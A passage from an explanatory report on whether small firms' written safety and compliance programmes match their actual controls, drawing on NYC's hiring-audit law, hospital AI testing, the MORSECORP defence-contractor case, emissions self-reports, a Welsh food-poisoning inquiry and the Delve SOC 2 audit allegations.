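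Commentators disagree about how much more the department could have done. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to start investigations on its own. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. If the auditors are right, the department could have asked employers without a posted audit whether they use a hiring tool and how much weight they give it. Outside researchers lack this information, which would resolve many cases of null compliance.

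### What the city did in 2026

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised to route and track complaints properly, seek technical advice, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also declined to investigate fully the potential violations that the state auditors had identified, though it said it might look at some of them. Employers that publish nothing and attract no complaint are therefore in much the same position as before.

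Samuel Levine became commissioner in January 2026 and made the department far more aggressive overall. It sued a delivery app and its chief executive over couriers' pay, won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency, and banned hidden hotel fees. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), a law firm's review from April, mentions no action under Local Law 144. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), given to the City Council in March, covers the department's record and plans but does not mention the law. Investigations can stay private, so neither source proves that the department did nothing, but hiring audits do not seem to have been an early priority.

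The department was probably short of expertise as well as inspectors. Levine reported 425 staff, 387 of whom worked on the department's own business, and more than 52,000 inspections in the previous year. An inspector can see on a visit whether a shop displays its prices, but to check a hiring tool she has to understand the software and find out how a manager used its scores.

Later in the year, the city's attention moved towards AI. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy was to enforce existing laws and make it easier for the city to challenge technology companies. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools and customer-service chatbots, and noted that the department had a larger budget, a new research and analytics division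 and a proposed rule on AI chatbots. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online portal for complaints. *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), on intro.nyc, lists the bill as still in committee. A better portal would help people who suspect they have a complaint, but most rejected applicants have no reason to suspect one.

### Hospitals and local testing

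Hospitals are deployers too, and they usually buy their AI. Many use predictive models that estimate, for example, a patient's risk of deteriorating. A model that was accurate where it was developed can perform worse on another hospital's patients, so local testing is an important control.

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to see how common that control is. In the survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Among hospitals with models, 61% said they had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system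 or built their own models.

The Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy, the US government's health technology office, reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use it.

The survey did not compare each hospital's answers with its written policies, so a hospital that never tested its models may never have claimed to. It does suggest that money and staff affect whether a deployer checks a purchased model at all. A poorer hospital still has clinicians, patient records and usually some technical staff. The chatbot firm has twelve people and may have no right to use the clinics' patient data for testing, so it likely faces greater obstacles. The percentages should not be applied to small software firms, and they probably overstate how much testing hospitals do, because the person who fills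 in the survey may not know how thorough a test was and "yes" is the more comfortable answer.

### Surveys of policy and practice

Business surveys address this question more directly when they ask the same organisations about both their rules and their practice. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) covered 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Of these, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Among those with a policy, only 34% regularly audited for AI tools that employees use without approval.

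About two-thirds of the organisations with a policy did not regularly check for one of the most obvious ways of breaking it. This does not measure how many policies were paper-only, because a policy may never have promised such audits, and a company could enforce its rules in another way, such as by blocking unapproved tools on its network. The sample is also unusual because every organisation in it had been breached, and it does not focus on small firms.

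Even a survey limited to small firms would measure only what firms say they do. In a firm of twelve, the founder who wrote the policy would probably answer the questions about both policy and practice, and reporting a gap would mean admitting to a stranger that the firm doesn't follow its own policy. The survey is therefore more likely to understate the gap than to exaggerate it, and self-reports in other industries give similar grounds for caution. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking for details that are harder to invent on the spot, such as "When did you last run the safety tests, and how many questions failed?" instead of "Do you test your AI system?"

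### Inside one startup

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) provides the closest look at a small deployer. It studied a startup that uses models made by others to build training and support tools for industrial workplaces. The company has about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was also its AI governance officer, so he could watch what happened after the documents were finished, which outside researchers can rarely do.

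On paper, the company was well ahead of most small firms, with certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and ISO 27001, the information security management standard. None of its products counted as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its leaders had decided to prepare in case future ones did. Yet before the study, AI governance existed mainly in the governance officer's head and in documents his colleagues rarely used. The study shows that a small firm can pass a certification audit while most of its developers have little to do with the certified system, though it does not claim that the company's certified controls had failed.

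In November 2025, eight employees spent ninety minutes on 14 requirements that the researchers had drawn from the Act. They wrote down what they already did, proposed ways to meet each requirement, and plotted the proposals by effort and impact. The researchers surveyed them before and after and followed the work for eight weeks.

The developers took some requirements seriously because they wanted the result anyway. For example, the Act requires logging, and the team also wanted a record of what the AI had done in each case because customers' error reports had been incomplete. It installed a monitoring program that served both purposes.

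The company was already meeting some other requirements without having written them down. When staff checked whether users could tell they were dealing with AI, they found that the product's labels, icons and introductory messages already made this clear, so they only had to document it. A checker who had asked for a disclosure policy beforehand might have failed the company on a control that was working.

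The team rated technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance as high effort and low impact. Developers already looked for risks when they debugged and reviewed code, but they saw a formal, auditable process as being for the auditors' benefit. On data governance, they were unsure what the Act expected of a company that does not train its own models. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that governance is likely to become performative when staff believe it serves only outside verification. Staff are more likely to take it seriously when it helps users or the developers themselves.

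The workshop improved some attitudes. One participant now saw governance as "less like a necessary evil". But it did not give participants more time, and seven of the eight agreed afterwards that governance competes with product quality for limited resources. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether the new habits will last, because a control that one person runs for four months and then drops would still have been running when the study ended.

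The study also covers only one company, which had certificates and willing managers. The participants were speaking to a colleague whose job was to promote governance. The researchers brought in an outside facilitator, and Papakyriakopoulos had no tie to the company, but this only reduces the problem. The prediction about performative compliance is based on what the developers thought of each requirement, and nobody observed them filling in a risk register for show.

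If the prediction is right, small deployers are hard to check, because staff are most likely to treat the documents they write for checkers as a formality. The logging example suggests a way around this. A clinic that wants to know whether the chatbot firm reviews flagged conversations may learn more from the logs the firm's developers use to fix faults than from a risk assessment they wrote for customers, because the developers need accurate logs for their own work.

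## When do written programmes fail to reflect real controls?

Most evidence on AI deployers comes from their own answers or from documents they chose to publish. In some older industries, an outsider later inspected or measured what a business had reported about itself. American military suppliers, chemical plants and a Welsh butcher have little in common with a chatbot firm, but each vouched for its own conduct before anyone checked it, as the firm does when it sends its safety policy to a clinic.

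### How a security score falls below zero

The US Department of Defense relies on about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Many hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Since 2016, the department has required those companies to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171. These include multi-factor authentication, where a user needs a second proof of identity besides a password, and rehearsing the company's response to a break-in.

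Contractors score themselves and enter the result in a Pentagon database. Under the federal rules on the official eCFR website, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for every requirement it has not met. Each unmet requirement costs one, three or five points. KLC Consulting's *NIST 800 171 Negative Score Video* counts 44 requirements worth five points, 14 worth three and 51 worth one. The last requirement, a written security plan, has no points attached, because nobody can score a company that lacks one. The score is therefore

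110 − (5 × unmet five-point items + 3 × unmet three-point items + unmet one-point items).

A contractor that met none of the requirements would lose 220 + 42 + 51 = 313 points and score −203. A company can meet most of the requirements and still have a negative score. For example, one that meets 70 of the 110 but misses thirty five-point items and ten three-point items scores −70. High scores are easier to interpret, since a company with 104 points can have at most six unmet requirements.

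### MORSECORP

MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had contracts with the US Army and Air Force under which it had to meet all 110 requirements. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company later admitted that it had not fully implemented them from January 2018 to February 2023, and that the lack of some controls could have led to serious break-ins or the theft of defence information. It also admitted that it had used an outside company to host its email without making sure that the host met the government's security standard.

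| Date | Event | Score in the Pentagon's database |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2021 | MORSECORP files its self-assessment | 104 |
| 2 May 2022 | It hires an outside consultant to check its security | 104 |
| 27 July 2022 | The consultant tells it that the score is −142 | 104 |
| March 2023 | The government serves a subpoena | 104 |
| June 2023 | MORSECORP changes its score | Lower than 104, but above −142 |

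For three years MORSECORP lacked much of the documentation as well as important controls, so it did not have a paper-only policy in the usual sense. It had no consolidated written plan for each of its systems until 21 January 2021, according to the settlement agreement published by the Department of Justice (2025). The company filed its near-perfect score of 104 that same day, while important controls were still missing.

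The company's own head of security brought the case. According to *For Better or MORSE* (2025), an account by the law firm Crowell & Moring, he alleged that he saw violations within weeks of joining and raised them with senior executives, including the chief executive. He said they disregarded him several times before agreeing to hire the consultant, whose report found the company out of compliance with 78% of the requirements. That is about 86 of the 110, whereas a score of 104 allows for at most six. The score of −142 is 252 points below a perfect score, or nearly three points for each unmet requirement. This is close to the average for the whole list, so a few heavily weighted items cannot explain the result.

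MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the requirements at any point in the five years, although its network could have changed in the eighteen months between the two scores. It is harder to establish what its managers believed in January 2021 than what they knew after July 2022, when they had the consultant's score but left the old one in the database for almost eleven months. Crowell & Moring point out that no rule expressly required an update after an outside assessment, and call this the first settlement based on a failure to make one. Even the corrected score was higher than the consultant's, according to Arnold & Porter's *Civil Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025).

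In March 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which $851,000 went to the whistleblower. The settlement covered claims for payment over the same five years (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025, *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations*). A company spokesperson told the journalist Raywood that the allegations were historic and that MORSECORP now had a score of 110, validated by a third party.

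The figure of 104 stood for 29 months, and nothing about the number itself revealed the gap. The consultant found it in less than three months, with the company's cooperation. A clinic that reads "yes" on the chatbot firm's questionnaire is in the same position as the Pentagon in 2021, except that the clinic cannot issue a subpoena and a departing employee has no prospect of a share in a federal settlement.

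### Was MORSECORP unusual?

Prosecuting one company does not show how many others have inflated their scores. *Reality check* (2019), by the security assessment firm Sera-Brynn, covers about 50 of the firm's contractor clients. The firm graded them between December 2017 and February 2019, using technical scans, interviews and a review of their policies. On average, the clients had fully implemented 39% of the requirements, and none had implemented all of them, although the Pentagon's deadline was December 2017.

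Sera-Brynn considered these figures optimistic, since its clients knew about the rules and had asked for help. The figures could also be too pessimistic, because a company that suspects a problem is more likely to hire an assessor, and an assessor that also advises on repairs has a commercial reason to find faults. A contractor could lack a control without having lied about it, because the Pentagon at the time accepted a security plan with a written schedule for closing the gaps. The study measured how much contractors had done but did not compare it to what each had claimed. Still, it suggests that a self-score of 104 in those years warranted checking.

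Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports a May 2026 survey of 302 contractors. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to such companies, commissioned the survey. The contractors' average self-score was +51, up from +33 a year earlier, but the share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. Only 1% felt completely prepared for certification.

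A vendor of compliance help benefits when contractors feel unsure, and nobody inspected the 302 networks to check whose doubts were justified. But upcoming assessments may explain why confidence fell. In May the contractors still expected mandatory outside assessments to begin in November, so many had probably started to look at their evidence as an assessor would. If so, confidence was high in 2024 because few had looked closely.

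A second vendor, Kiteworks, published a survey in the same week. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that confidence rose in that survey, perhaps because the two companies asked about different things. Contractors in both surveys claimed more than they could comfortably prove.

A clinic could borrow CyberSheath's second question. Besides asking a founder whether staff review flagged conversations, it could ask how sure she is and what she would show an inspector. An honest founder could then easily admit doubt, which a yes-or-no box doesn't let her do.

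### The outside assessments that did not start

The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were not consistently meeting the cybersecurity requirements. In response, the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2020 to verify compliance. Most contractors subject to the 110 requirements would have had to pass an assessment by an approved outside firm every three years and affirm each year that they still complied.

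The programme's self-assessment phase began on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments were to become a general requirement on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended them on 13 July 2026. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), which announced the suspension, says high compliance costs drive innovative companies out of defence work. It keeps the self-assessments and promises "select government-led assessments" in the meantime.

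Lawyers disagreed about whether the Department of War could still require outside assessments while its programme was paused. Holland & Knight (2026) wrote at the end of July that it could do so for a particular contract. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, described a companion memo directing officials to remove such requirements from new solicitations and existing contracts. The department's programme page supports the view that it could not require them, because it states that the paused programme may require only self-assessments.

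The review was meant to take 60 days, but Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, found the department still working through contractors' comments on 9 September. It received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. The original start date then passed, and by December 2026, ten years after the Pentagon introduced the 110 requirements, outside assessment had still not become generally mandatory. Some contractors buy an assessment anyway, and BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* notes that assessors are still working.

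Self-scores matter more now than they did for MORSECORP. In 2021 a contractor had to file a score, but the Pentagon set no pass mark. According to BDO, a contractor now needs a self-assessed score of at least 88 to earn even conditional status, which lets it compete while it fixes the rest. The average score in CyberSheath's survey was 51. A contractor with that score can close the gap by installing controls, but marking itself more generously costs much less.

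Not all government checks look at practice either. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) sets out several levels of assessment, and the medium level relies on the contractor's own security plan. Inside Defense's *Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard* quotes an official who said his team checks whether a company is "likely complying based on what you are saying". A well-written plan for controls that nobody operates could pass that check, so a buyer who sees "assessed by the government" on a small company's website should ask which level it was.

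### Reported emissions and measured air

Security assessors still depend on records and staff that the contractor controls. Air pollution reports can be compared with more independent evidence, because the reporting company does not control the air being measured. Large American industrial plants must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. They may estimate the amounts, and the agency seldom checks the figures. Reported emissions fell steeply in the years after the scheme began.

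De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the emissions that plants reported with readings from the EPA's air monitors. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always measure a matching fall in concentrations.

Such a mismatch can have innocent explanations. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and small workshops, the wind may carry a plant's emissions elsewhere, and a plant that adopts a better estimation method can report a fall without any change in the air. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore also tested the first digits of the reported figures. Under Benford's law, which holds for many sets of naturally varying amounts, the share of figures that begin with the digit *d* is about log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% begin with 1 and under 5% begin with 9. The monitor readings followed a similar falling pattern, but the plants'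 reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not.

Rounding and crude estimates can also distort the digits, so the test can flag unreliable reports but cannot prove that anyone lied or identify the plant at fault. It also needs far more numbers than a chatbot firm with six test reports a year can provide. A buyer with a long export of review times could look for a related sign, such as implausibly regular intervals.

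The comparison with the monitors applies better here. A checker learns most from evidence that the reporting firm does not write, such as the chatbot's replies to a tester or the model provider's usage records, which cover requests even if the firm does not log them. Neither measures harm to patients as directly as a monitor measures lead.

### The butcher's plan

In September 2005 an outbreak of *E. coli* O157, a bacterium that can destroy the kidneys, spread through schools in South Wales. There were 157 cases, most of them in children, and a five-year-old boy, Mason Jones, died. The source was cooked meat from John Tudor & Son, a butcher in Bridgend that supplied school meals. The business had used the same vacuum-packing machine for raw and cooked meat, which let bacteria pass from one to the other.

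The butcher William Tudor had a written HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points) plan, which identifies each step where food could become dangerous and names the control that prevents it. One of the most basic controls for a butcher is keeping raw and cooked meat apart. Council inspectors had visited the premises and accepted the plan. Hugh Pennington, who chaired *The Public Inquiry into the September 2005 Outbreak of E.coli O157 in South Wales* (2009), found that the inspectors had failed to assess the plan properly or notice how far the business fell short. He placed the main responsibility on Tudor, who had falsified records and lied to inspectors. Tudor went to prison for food-hygiene offences.

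The business was small, and the inspectors were in the same room as the machine that was evidence of the danger. They could have compared the plan with how the machine was used by watching someone pack a ham. Pennington recommended that inspections normally be unannounced and that inspectors routinely talk to employees, who know which machine they use when they are busy.

The disaster shows that an inspector can visit a business without testing its controls. One case cannot show how often accepted plans are false, and most butchers with poor plans do not kill anyone. A clinic manager who visits the chatbot firm and only skims its policy repeats the council's mistake. She would learn more by watching the support lead handle the next flagged conversation in the review queue.

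### Pressure without inspection

All these businesses had to satisfy someone who wanted a good report and rarely checked it. The Pentagon wanted a score, and a contractor that admitted to scoring −142 might have lost work. This kind of pressure could explain much of the gap between written programmes and real controls, if businesses that face real scrutiny follow their programmes more often.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an EPA policy, sites that find, report and correct their own violations can receive reduced penalties. They treated the use of that policy as a public commitment to self-policing and examined which sites went on to improve their compliance.

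Sites were more likely to follow through on a commitment to self-police when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor compliance records, which most needed self-policing, were significantly less likely to follow through.

Surveillance and threats, both forms of pressure, thus had different effects. A threat may produce a promise from a manager who doesn't intend to change anything, whereas regular inspection exposes the later neglect. The study is observational, so sites under heavy surveillance may have differed in ways the data missed. It also compares more inspection with less, at industrial plants with environmental staff. A chatbot firm that no regulator has ever visited gets less inspection than any of those plants, and nothing in the study suggests that its promises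 would be more likely to be kept.

Customers can sometimes do an inspector's job. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, examined companies in China certified to ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards. Companies put the standard into practice more thoroughly when their customers monitored them and were likely to punish failure. This may be the most relevant finding for a small deployer, because the clinics are the only outsiders it deals with every week, but it offers little reassurance if the clinics ask no questions after signing the contract.

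Research on ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, shows why a yearly audit may not be enough. *Corporate Greening through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that employees often treated the system as paperwork for the auditors, while the daily environmental work went on separately. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that the environmental performance of certified sites depended on how well they had put the standard into practice, so two sites with the same certificate could differ in the performance a buyer cares about.

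Those auditors came every year, by appointment, and concentrated on the management system. Pressure without inspection therefore fits the evidence well as an explanation, if "inspection" means looking at the work itself. The South Wales inspectors did visit, as ISO auditors do, but both could miss the packing machine or its equivalent.

### Too few people

Owners of small firms would probably blame a lack of staff first, and Sera-Brynn's findings partly support them. Contractors with more than $500 million in annual revenue had implemented 57% of the requirements on average. Those with $5 million or less had the highest share of missing controls, up to 95% in the worst case. The assessors attributed the problems to a shortage of money and people to fix them. IT staff usually welcomed the findings because they had already suspected as much.

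Yet contractors with revenue below $50 million and those with revenue between $50 million and $500 million had both implemented 34% on average. If staff numbers were the main cause, the larger contractors should have done better. In CyberSheath's survey, 53% of contractors called their compliance budgets about right and another 24% called them more than sufficient, even though the average score was far below 110. This weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it, because respondents may not know what full compliance would cost.

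A shortage can also explain why MORSECORP lacked controls, but not why it reported having them. A short-staffed contractor could still have filed −142. Likewise, the chatbot firm could truthfully write that "staff review flagged conversations on weekdays when the support lead is in". Small firms seldom write such sentences, because customers compare them with a competitor's promise of review within an hour. Without inspections, a firm can safely claim controls it doesn't have.

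Controls that staff must repeat are especially vulnerable when a firm is short-staffed. Among Sera-Brynn's clients, 91% had not tested their response to a security incident. They had postponed testing to work on the technical requirements, which someone can often meet by installing a tool once and leaving it running. For the same reason, the firm's dosage filter will probably stay in use longer than its daily reviews.

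### Templates

Ready-made templates are the explanation with the least evidence, though also the easiest to believe. None of the studies compared firms that bought their documents with firms that wrote their own. The MORSECORP case is slight evidence against this explanation, because the company went three years without the required plan and its controls were missing throughout.

Templates can also help. In 2005, Britain's Food Standards Agency began issuing a pack called *Safer food, better business* to small caterers, who often lacked the expertise to write a HACCP plan. It contains ready-made safety methods and a diary in which staff record each day's checks. A café owner who keeps the diary honestly has a better system than one who wrote an original plan but doesn't use it.

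The harm a template does probably depends on how much it leaves the firm to fill in. If it has blanks for names, times and results, somebody has to decide who does the work, whereas a complete template lets a firm claim controls it has never discussed. Suppose the chatbot firm copied its promise to test every prompt change from a larger company's policy. The founder may not have known that the larger company had an automated test system, and that her own staff would have to run the questions by hand. With too few staff to do that, the firm would have made a false claim by copying the policy. This effect of templates is plausible, but researchers have yet to measure it.

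### Rules the firm does not understand

There is much stronger evidence for misunderstanding. One of the 110 requirements is to control "mobile code", small programs that a computer downloads and runs, often from a web page. Many of Sera-Brynn's clients thought it referred to mobile phones, and 87% had not implemented it. Many also thought "local" access meant access from inside the office network, so they set up multi-factor authentication only for remote workers. Contractors who made these mistakes could honestly mark both requirements as met.

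Some requirements were impossible to follow correctly without help. Contractors have to label documents that contain protected information, but 91% of the clients had not done so, which they said was because the government was sending them unlabelled documents. Small AI deployers depend on model providers in a similar way. If a provider changes a model without clear notice, the chatbot firm cannot test the change before release, even if its policy requires it to.

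*Enforced Self-Regulation, Prescription, and Conceptions of Compliance within Small Businesses* (Fairman and Yapp, 2005) examines small food businesses in Britain. Modern food law expected owners to identify their own hazards and choose suitable controls, but many thought compliance meant doing whatever the inspector had told them to do on the last visit. They rarely assessed themselves against the law between visits, and specific instructions suited them better than general duties.

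An owner who thinks compliance means doing what the inspector asks can sincerely sign a statement of compliance while her kitchen breaks the law in ways the inspector never mentioned. The finding also applies to AI deployers, but a café owner has at least had an inspector tell her what is wrong, while the founder of a chatbot firm may never meet one. If the founder also waits for instructions, her only idea of compliance will be the documents that customers request.

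Misunderstanding cannot excuse William Tudor, who lied to inspectors, or MORSECORP's managers, who had a consultant's report for most of a year. It is also a weaker explanation for breaking a voluntary safety policy than for breaking a legal duty, because a firm ought to understand a promise it wrote itself. That reasoning does not hold if the firm copied the promise or had an AI model draft it. A checker can quickly find out whether the founder understands the policy by asking what "the safety set" contains and what would count as a failure.

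The remedy also depends on the explanation. Closer inspection would have exposed MORSECORP. The contractor who mistook mobile code for mobile phones needed someone to explain one sentence, and a heavier fine would not have helped him understand it.

### When formal programmes improve conduct

Paperwork has some value even though some programmes fail. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, compared about 3,000 American industrial sites and found that those certified to ISO 14001 reduced their pollution more than those without a certificate. They tried to account for the likelihood that cleaner companies seek certification. The emissions data came from the same self-reports that de Marchi and Hamilton had reason to doubt, so part of the improvement may exist only in the reports.

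The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a worse record. Members promised to follow a code of safe and clean practice, but during the years covered by *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), no outsider verified that they did, and the industry did not expel those that failed. Members improved more slowly than comparable companies that had never joined. Different companies joined the two schemes, so the contrast cannot isolate the effect of outside audits, but it is consistent with Short and Toffel's finding that commitments need to be backed by surveillance.

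*Corporate Compliance Systems* (Parker and Nielsen, 2009) examines whether formal programmes matter, using a survey of 999 large Australian businesses about how they complied with competition and consumer law. Businesses with more of the formal elements, such as written policies, training and complaints procedures, reported somewhat better management of compliance in practice. Managers' commitment to compliance, their oversight and planning, and the business's resources also mattered.

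These are self-reports too, so flattering answers may explain some of the association. All the businesses were much larger than the chatbot firm. A large company uses a written programme to give instructions to people the chief executive will never meet, while a firm of twelve can give them in conversation.

Writing a control down may still help small deployers protect time for it. If the policy names the support lead as the reviewer and sets aside an hour each morning, she can point to it when the founder wants her on a sales call instead, though the founder still has to let her keep the hour.

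## What can the documents alone reveal?

A clinic that asks the chatbot firm about safety will usually receive only documents, such as the policy, a completed questionnaire and perhaps an auditor's report. A careful reader can sometimes spot a false claim in these, and is more likely to if she can compare documents from several firms. In March 2026 an anonymous group published such a comparison, using hundreds of audit reports linked to one compliance-software company, Delve. The group's accusations remain unproven, and some of its evidence is much stronger than the rest.

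### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies pass security audits. Many of its customers want a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's security controls. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on one date, and a Type II report covers how they operated over a period. Small AI companies often need a SOC 2 report before a large customer will sign a contract. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* named AI startups among Delve's clients, although one of them said it was not a customer, according to Infinity Compliance.

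In a SOC 2 report, the company describes its systems and lists its controls. The auditor chooses and runs a test for each control, records the results and gives an overall opinion. Customers who read the report rely on the auditor having done this independently.

In late December 2025, a few hundred Delve clients received an email saying that anyone could open a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft reports. Staff at several of those clients pooled what they knew and published an analysis under the name DeepDelver. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, counted 575 files, of which 81 were forms for the security standard ISO 27001 and 494 were SOC 2 reports. Of the SOC 2 reports, 259 were Type II. The group alleges that Delve generated the reports from its own template and that audit firms signed them without independent testing. Four of its findings come from the text of the files:

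- One stock sentence, about security software that scans devices, appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports.
- Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and overall opinion, while the spaces for the client's description, network diagram and signature were still blank.
- All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test the same four controls, and gave the same reasons.
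- Small changes in wording arrived in batches. In early August 2025, for example, one sentence gained the word "The", and later reports kept it.

DeepDelver's members were dissatisfied customers, and they are hard to question because they are anonymous. But they posted the files, so other people can check the counts. They also admitted things that reflect badly on themselves. One member's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them.

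### One sentence in 493 files

The stock sentence appeared in 99.8% of the SOC 2 reports, which some commentators wrongly took to mean that the reports were almost the same. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, wrote that 493 of the 494 were "nearly identical". WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* made the same mistake. It also claimed that 259 companies' reports contained the same keyboard-mashed test data, but DeepDelver found such entries only in some rows of the spreadsheet.

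The 99.8% figure means that 493 of the 494 files shared one 19-word sentence. Two reports could both contain that sentence and differ everywhere else, so the figure does not measure how similar the full reports were. DeepDelver argues separately that the reports matched almost throughout, and compares some of them side by side. Measuring this would require comparing the full text of all 121,771 pairs of reports (494 × 493 ÷ 2), which a computer could do easily.

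Even a correct count of shared sentences is weak evidence of whether a control operates. All 493 companies may have installed software that scans their devices, and an honest adviser could have given each the same sentence to describe it. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common author, because people who write independently rarely make the same grammatical error. DeepDelver found one ungrammatical sentence about security policies in 492 of the reports. But the reports would also have a common author if the companies had all bought the same template.

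A checker should therefore compare how likely the same text would be if the audits were genuine with how likely it would be if somebody had copied them. The scanning sentence is likely in both cases, so it barely helps her decide. She needs a statement that would always appear in copied audits but only rarely in genuine ones.

In the one report without the stock sentence, the client had replaced the standard description with a detailed account of its own security. According to DeepDelver, the controls and the auditor's results were still the same as in the other reports, so the auditor had not tested many of the measures the client described. The client also wrote that the audit covered five areas, including privacy and confidentiality, but the tests covered only security. A customer could have noticed that from this report alone by looking for a test in each of the five areas.

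### Four controls nobody could test

The four controls in the Type II reports were security incident response, announcements of changes in key roles, cyber insurance, and deletion of departing customers' data. In each case, according to the reports, the auditor could not test the control because nothing had happened to trigger it.

An auditor can properly report that a company had no relevant events. If no customer left during the three months, for example, there is no deletion to examine. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of companies report no events. Suppose each company has a probability *p* of at least one such event during the period, and events at one company do not affect the others. The probability that none of *n* companies has an event is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

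| Chance that one company has the event | Chance that none of 259 companies does |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 7% |
| 5% | About 2 in a million |
| 20% | Less than 1 in 10 trillion trillion |

The statement about security incidents is the least suspicious. If "incident" means a serious breach, a small company might well have only a 1% chance of having one in a three-month period, and 259 clean records would be mildly surprising. DeepDelver accepts that possibly none of the companies had a breach. If the word also covers a lost laptop or a password typed into a fake login page, the chance at each company is probably above 5%, and 259 clean records are hard to believe.

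Companies lose customers much more often than they suffer breaches. If 20% of companies lose at least one customer in three months, it is practically impossible for 259 companies to lose none. Even a 5% chance of that would require no more than about 1.2% of companies to lose a customer in that time, and few people who have sold software subscriptions would believe a rate that low. The statement about key roles is nearly as implausible, since startups hire and reorganise often. If each company had a 10% chance of making a significant change, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about 1 in 700 billion.

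The calculation treats companies as independent, but security incidents can cluster, because a flaw in a widely used program may expose many companies in the same week. Clustering makes a quarter with no incidents more likely than the table suggests. It matters less for customer losses, because customers mostly leave for their own reasons. The 259 files may also represent fewer than 259 companies, since the spreadsheet contained test entries and more than one draft for at least one client, and some startups may have had no customers to lose. But even if only 130 companies had customers, the chance that none lost one would be about 1 in 4 trillion if each had a 20% chance of losing one.

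A more serious objection is that these were drafts, and an auditor might have planned to replace the standard wording after asking each client what had happened. The arithmetic shows that nobody had established the facts when the text went into the drafts, but not that the text survived into the reports customers read. DeepDelver answers that it compared drafts with the final versions some clients had published, and that only a digital signature had changed. Its examples cover only a few companies, so auditors may have corrected other drafts.

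An auditor can test the insurance control without arithmetic, by asking for the company's cyber insurance certificate. The reports instead gave the lack of cyber incidents as the reason for not testing it, which makes no sense, since a company can have a policy without having had an incident. A clinic with a single report could catch this by checking that each result addresses the control listed beside it.

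The order in which the parts of an audit report were written is also strong evidence, though outsiders rarely see it. An auditor might reasonably draft the overall opinion in advance, because much of its wording is standard, but cannot know the test results before receiving the company's description of its systems. A clinic receives the finished report, in which the description and the results are both already complete.

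### Delve's denial and its concessions

Delve denied the allegations from the start, telling clients after the December email that the claims were false and that their audit reports remained valid. In early April 2026 it published *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, in which it conceded that it grew quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve said it was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, offering active customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, and halting any automation involving auditors' work. It also promised to make clear that its ready-made policies, board minutes and risk assessments were only starting points.

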